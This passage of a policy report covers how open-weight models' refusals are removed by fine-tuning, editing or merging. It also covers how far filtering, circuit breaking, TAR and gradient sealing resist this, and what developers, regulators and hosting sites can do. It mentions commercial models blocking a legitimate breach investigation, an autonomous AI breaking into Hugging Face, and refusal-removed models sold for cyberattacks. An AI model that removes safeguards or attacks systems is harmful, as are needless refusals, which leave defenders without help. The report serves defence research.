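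The study measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on these, so the study dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. The filtered models scored no better than chance on this harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less knowledge than the unprotected model to which circuit breaking was applied, but more than the same model after circuit breaking.

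Filtering showed its advantage when the models were tampered with. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, as one would expect if those models lacked the knowledge.

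The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. This is a much better trade-off than TAR's, although the models were compared only on standard question-answering tests and were not trained as chatbots.

### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information it never learned if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use the supplied text, so it complements filtering. But no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied.

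If a person can find the right paper, the model adds less than if it had supplied the knowledge. Its help could still be valuable for tasks that require combining many sources, but a test with the answer in a single abstract does not measure that.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information by adding papers rewritten with deliberate errors to the final phase of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

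Fine-tuning a model for 10,000 steps is less expensive than it sounds. The attack's 305 million tokens amount to less than 0.06% of the text used to train the model. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probable cost of the fine-tuning at about $200. The post adds that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. Finding suitable training text may be harder for an attacker than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether that is a serious obstacle.

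Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that data filtering can durably remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but not knowledge of narrower topics, nor general tendencies such as toxicity and willingness to answer harmful requests. Filtering therefore does not replace safety tuning. They also cite a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, which suggests that the details of the filter matter.

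Data filtering is particularly difficult for cybersecurity because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Models can also gain hacking skill through practice after pretraining, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering the pretraining data would not prevent that.

### Blocking later learning

Filtering happens before a model is trained, so it does not control what people teach the model after release. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tried to address this through preemptive unlearning, which aims to make a model resist learning a forbidden subject, whether or not it already knows anything about it.

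Their method relies on gates inside the model, which control how much of a signal passes through. When a gate's input is far below zero, small changes to the weights behind it barely affect the output. Fine-tuning follows those small effects, so it gets almost no signal telling it how to change these weights. The method uses this in three stages:

1. **Expose.** Fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject.
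2. **Localise.** Find the gates whose inputs rose most as the copy learned.
3. **Seal.** Discard the copy, return to the original weights and train those gates to have strongly negative inputs whenever the model reads text on the forbidden subject.

The final stage minimises:

L_suppress + λ₁ × L_seal + λ₂ × L_retain

L_suppress discourages answers on the forbidden subject, and L_retain preserves ordinary ability. L_seal is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the selected gates, where u is a gate's input and τ is a negative threshold. If τ were −4, a gate with an input of −1 would add a penalty of 9 before averaging, while one with an input of −5 would add nothing.

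Li and colleagues tested prevention with facts about 20 authors whom the models had never encountered. An attacker then trained each model on those facts. The defender had the attacker's exact data in the easier test and different facts about the same authors in the harder one. The figures below show how much of the material the model could reproduce halfway through the attack.

| Model | No defence | Defender has different facts | Defender has the same facts |
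|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

The harder test is more realistic because a developer cannot know what data an attacker will use. In that test, the defence helped the smaller models modestly and did not help the largest. Another measure is the highest score an attacker could reach while keeping at least 90% of the model's general ability. This was 86% for the defended Llama-3.1-8B, worse than the 54% for the undefended one.

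Results on hazardous knowledge were better. On Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, accuracy after an attack was 34.1% in biology, compared with 65.4% without a defence, and 30.2% in cybersecurity, compared with 43.8%. But Zephyr already contained this knowledge, so the experiment tested whether it stayed suppressed, not whether the method prevented new learning. Older methods came within about a percentage point of the new method. The attack lasted 150 steps, compared with 10,000 in Deep Ignorance.

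The defended models could still learn economics, a harmless subject, about as well as undefended ones. Open-weight models need this ability so that people can adapt them for legitimate purposes.

### What this implies for merging

All the tampering in these studies is fine-tuning, direct edits or changes to internal activity. Casper and colleagues list merging among the threats that researchers had not yet tested against tamper-resistant training, and a version of their paper posted in August 2026 still describes those threats as unstudied. How well each defence withstands merging is therefore an open question, but how the defence works gives some indication.

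If someone fine-tunes a protected model and merges the result back with a coefficient of one, the merge reproduces the fine-tuned model, so the results on fine-tuning apply directly. CRL should then give modest protection against harmless fine-tuning, and circuit breaking should give none. Lower coefficients would probably do less damage, but nobody has measured this.

TAR and gradient sealing work by obstructing training, and Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR depends mainly on disrupting the first few training steps. A donor made from an unprotected version of the same model could bypass these defences, because merging adds its finished task vector to the protected model without training that model. The failure of fine-tuning defences against simpler methods makes this more plausible. However, the defence may have moved the weights so far that the donor's changes no longer work as intended,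 as happens with weights designed to spoil merges. Experiments would be needed to show which effect is stronger.

There is more reason for confidence about filtered models, because a merge cannot supply knowledge that none of the merged models has. A donor derived from an unfiltered model that was trained separately from scratch would generally be incompatible with the filtered model. Adding the missing knowledge would therefore probably require fine-tuning the filtered model on dangerous text, an attack that the filtered models in Deep Ignorance resisted.

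However, that person would need to succeed only once, because anyone else could then download the donor model and merge it at almost no cost. Filtering also doesn't protect refusals on other subjects, which a merge could weaken as easily as in any other model.

Researchers could test much of this with already public models, including the filtered models and several of the defended versions of Llama. They could merge each one with a donor model that has a harmless skill and a donor model whose refusals have been removed, then measure refusals and hazardous knowledge before and after merging.

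## Decisions about releasing and hosting weights

No training method has yet made refusals reliably hard to remove from an open-weight model. A developer who publishes weights should therefore assume that some people will run the model without refusals, whether they merge it, fine-tune it or edit it directly. The developer can still choose what to publish, when, and after which tests. Hosting sites and governments can influence what happens to copies of the weights after release.

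### Release options

Withholding a model's weights is the most reliable way to protect it from tampering. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with their most capable models. Outsiders cannot merge such a model, but they also cannot study its weights or run it on their own computers.

A staged release begins with limited access, through the developer's own service or for chosen partners, and ends with public weights. Casper and colleagues see the early stages as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and change the safeguards or the release plan. Z.ai staged its release of GLM-5.3, and the German site KIberblick reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August 2026, two weeks after the announcement. The four outside evaluations described earlier all came out after the release, so they could not affect the decision. Staging helps most if the developer waits for such results and is prepared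 to stop the release.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep the best one private. The public model might be smaller, or the developer might have filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Anyone who removes its refusals gains less, but ordinary users also get a less useful model.

The remaining option is to publish a capable model after testing it with its safeguards removed. The test tells the developer roughly what the public will be able to do with the model, but it does not make the model safer.

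In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose choosing among such options by risk. Under their tiered approach, a developer would release a model's weights openly only if it had credible evidence that it could mitigate the risks. They found no common standard for this decision, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Their own standard would be hard to meet because current safeguards fail under determined tampering. A developer could rarely cite the model's refusals as evidence of safety, and would have to show that the model is not too dangerous without them.

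### OpenAI's worst-case tests

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b with its safeguards removed before publishing the weights in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. For biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also assessed whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

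In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what a skilled attacker could do with an open-weight model. They assumed a team that could collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Further training brought the model's refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few attackers could match.

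They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both areas.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | Slightly better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the others | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with other open-weight models | Generally the strongest, mostly by small margins | Not compared |

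One biology test asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The safety-tuned model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the safety-tuned version would have missed this ability. But the retrained model fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

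SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

The hacking results barely changed, partly because the original model had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

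OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the tests, concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Both findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training. The study could also make gpt-oss look safer than it is, because the training dataset was fairly small, the tools were basic, and an attacker could try restoring biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, although outside groups gave feedback.

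The conclusion about cybersecurity applies only to gpt-oss. A year later, evaluators found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits. The method is still useful, but developers need to repeat it for each new model and keep improving the simulated attack.

Wallace and colleagues did not test merging, but a donor model fine-tuned from gpt-oss can contribute only what someone has already trained into it. Tests with a large training budget should therefore give a reasonable upper estimate for a merge with one such donor. They are less informative about merges that combine several donors with different skills.

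### Marginal risk

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In terms of capability alone:

added capability = new model without safeguards − best available model without safeguards

If the best available model scores 0.40 on a scale of harmful capability and a new one scores 0.45, releasing the new model adds 0.05, even if its safety gap is much larger. A new model that scored 0.35 would add nothing by this measure.

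This reasoning has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. If six releases each add 0.05, the best available score rises from 0.40 to 0.70, even though each developer's contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. In the example, a fixed limit of 0.60 would rule out the last two releases.

Judgements about a release also depend on which model it is compared with. A closed model may be just as capable, but its developer can close a user's account. An older open-weight model may have similar test scores but be harder to run or make more mistakes. The safety-floor argument for merging a tuned model with its pretrained version also relies on an imperfect comparison, because the pretrained model is available but much less useful.

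### The cases for openness and restriction

Open weights allow some research that a hosted service cannot support. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The merging experiments also depended on open weights, because merging models requires access to their weights.

The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but acknowledge there is little direct research on open-weight models. A model that costs millions of dollars to train and that outsiders cannot rebuild may not spread its benefits the way ordinary software does.

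Privacy and defence both mattered when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. The company disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), a post on the company's site, says that its team first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which included real attack commands. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that the team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. AI agents helped reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no attacker data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

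This case strongly illustrates the value of a capable open-weight model, although it comes from a company whose business depends on open models. It is weaker evidence for releasing ever more capable ones, since GLM-5.2 was already available and was sufficient for the task. Closed providers could also loosen restrictions for verified defenders, but the defenders would still have to send them sensitive data.

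Supporters of openness also want to prevent a few companies or countries from controlling the technology. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that researchers think China's embrace of open weights is helping it close the gap with the United States. That gives US policymakers a reason to support American open-weight models. But a race to publish the best model makes it harder for any one developer to withhold its weights.

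The main argument for restriction is that releases cannot be reversed and models keep getting more capable. Özcan and colleagues accept that there has been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. According to Stokel-Walker, George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were almost as good as frontier ones and available to anyone regardless of intent. Kurtz has a commercial interest because his company sells protection against cyberattacks, but the evaluations of GLM-5.3 broadly support his claim about capability.

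The evidence of harm is clearer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Lambert's observation that few serious attacks had followed GLM-5.3's release therefore does not apply to open-weight models in general.

### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, broadly the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from keeping technical documentation for regulators and from giving information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and share them freely. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

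The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate other models, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains. A model with 8 billion weights would reach that level only after training on about 200 trillion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token. That is almost 400 times as many tokens as the Deep Ignorance models were trained on. The models that appear most often on the lists of refusal-removed models are therefore probably too small to trigger the presumption.

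Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

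A merge normally falls far below both. With one donor, the formula requires about three operations per weight: a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition. For a model the size of GLM-5.3, the sum is:

3 × 700 billion = 2.1 trillion operations

The lower threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is about 16 billion times as high. Counting the donor's own training would rarely change the result. The 10,000-step fine-tuning attack on the Deep Ignorance models took roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/2,600 of the lower threshold.

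The amount of computing power used may not settle every case. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the threshold as a rule of thumb; the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A merge that removed the refusals of a very capable model could arguably meet that test with very little computing power. The FAQ's wording suggests otherwise, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

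Even a person who became a provider would have duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The threshold also applies only to outsiders. If the original developer merges or fine-tunes its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

The EU rules therefore affect merging mainly through the original developer, who must consider what others might do with the weights if the model poses systemic risk. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Commission's voluntary code of practice acknowledges that monitoring is difficult after an open release and encourages safeguards and clear documentation beforehand.

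### Rules in the United States and China

Under a voluntary framework, the US government asks AI companies to share previews of powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The framework follows an executive order of 2 June 2026.

The White House's plan for vetting AI models reportedly exempts open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three anonymous people familiar with the policy. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, writes that the exemption covers open-weight models made by US companies and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The reports agree on the exemption but may rely on the same sources. Without a public text, outsiders cannot check how the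 exemption defines an open-weight model or whether it has exceptions.

If the reports are right, the exemption covers the models for which a review before release matters most. The government can still test an open-weight model once it is public, as it did with GLM-5.3, but by then it is too late to stop people from downloading the weights.

Federal policy does not require developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒. When an American start-up began selling a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that US companies could sell dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

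The web address of *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to the US considering a ban on open-weight AI, but the reports of the exemption, published two days later, suggested looser rules. A US ban would do little about weights that are already public or that developers publish outside the US.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the risks of advanced models.

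### Hosting sites

Hugging Face's content policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' archive of the policy, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Hugging Face can remove a model, disable access to it or suspend the account. It also requires uploaders to reduce the risk of people using their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

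The policy does not clearly cover models whose refusals have been removed. People may do this for research, role-play or crime, and the weights look much the same in each case, so moderators have to rely heavily on what publishers write about their models.

Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Another GLM-5.3 model from the same account, also with its refusals removed, stayed online. Its publisher claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to offer models explicitly for cyberattacks, including one whose creators say they tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left others.

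If moderators act mainly on models' names, publishers have a reason to choose blander ones. Blander names would make the models harder for criminals to find, but would also deprive well-meaning users of a warning before they choose a donor model.

The GLM-5.3 model that stayed online is a gated download, which means users must accept conditions before getting the files. A gate adds a small obstacle and can give the publisher a record of who requested access, but it cannot stop anyone who has the files from uploading them elsewhere.

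This has already happened on a large scale with image models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face is hosting 5,000 nonconsensual AI models of real people* (2025) reports that when Civitai, another hosting site, banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, users organised a campaign to archive the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Takedowns still reduce casual access, especially if several large sites act together, but they work poorly when a determined group has time to make copies.

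Image models also appear to be lightly moderated. A European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and that only 3% had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The finding does not apply directly to text models, but it suggests that a site's written policy is a poor guide to how much it enforces.

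Labels and ancestry records could help people who want to avoid unsafe models. Hugging Face lets users flag content, supports tags that warn about unsuitable material and promotes model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations (Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*). If a merge included a model with its refusals removed, a reliable ancestry record would also let the site warn anyone who downloaded the merge or planned to use it in another one.

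Publishers would have to disclose a model's ancestry, or the site would have to infer it from the weights. Most models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed, and Casper and colleagues describe tracing a model's origins as an open technical problem. They note that open-weight models often pass between many parties in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is responsible for harm.

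### Licences

A licence can forbid harmful uses or the publication of altered versions, but many licences do neither. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, according to Z.ai's page for the model, but chose the MIT licence for the related GLM-5.3-Flash. The MIT licence lets people use, modify and redistribute a work for almost any purpose if they keep the copyright notice. Publishing a merged version of an MIT-licensed model that no longer refuses harmful requests would not in itself breach the licence.

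Restrictive licence terms are difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. A developer cannot see what people do with its model on private computers, and suing an anonymous user in another country is rarely practical.

Licences have more influence over companies, which are identifiable and have assets and lawyers. A licence that banned versions with refusals removed would also give the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to take one down. Moderators could judge whether a model breached the licence more easily than they could judge its purpose. However, the developer would have to be willing to send the requests, and copies on other sites would remain.

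### Which measures could affect merging

Some of these measures affect users who weaken refusals by accident differently from users who want to remove them. For example, a label that warns the first group also helps the second find a suitable donor model.

| Measure | Accidental loss of refusals | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the weights | Prevents merging | Prevents merging |
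| Delaying their release | Postpones merging | Postpones merging |
| Publishing a weaker or filtered model | Limits what a merge can expose | Limits what a merge can expose |
| Labels and ancestry records | Could warn users about unsafe donors | Could make unsafe donors easier to find |
| Gated downloads | Could show a warning | Slow redistribution slightly |
| Takedowns | Remove some unsafe donors | Slow redistribution, but copies remain |
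| Licence terms | Little effect | May deter companies |
| EU duties for people who modify models | Rarely apply | Rarely apply |

Hosting sites could do more to reduce accidental losses of safety tuning by testing the models that people most often use in merges. They could run the same comparison of donor and starting model that a developer should run before a merge, regardless of what the publisher had written about the model. Downloads are concentrated in a small number of accounts, so a site could cover much of the use without testing every model it hosts.
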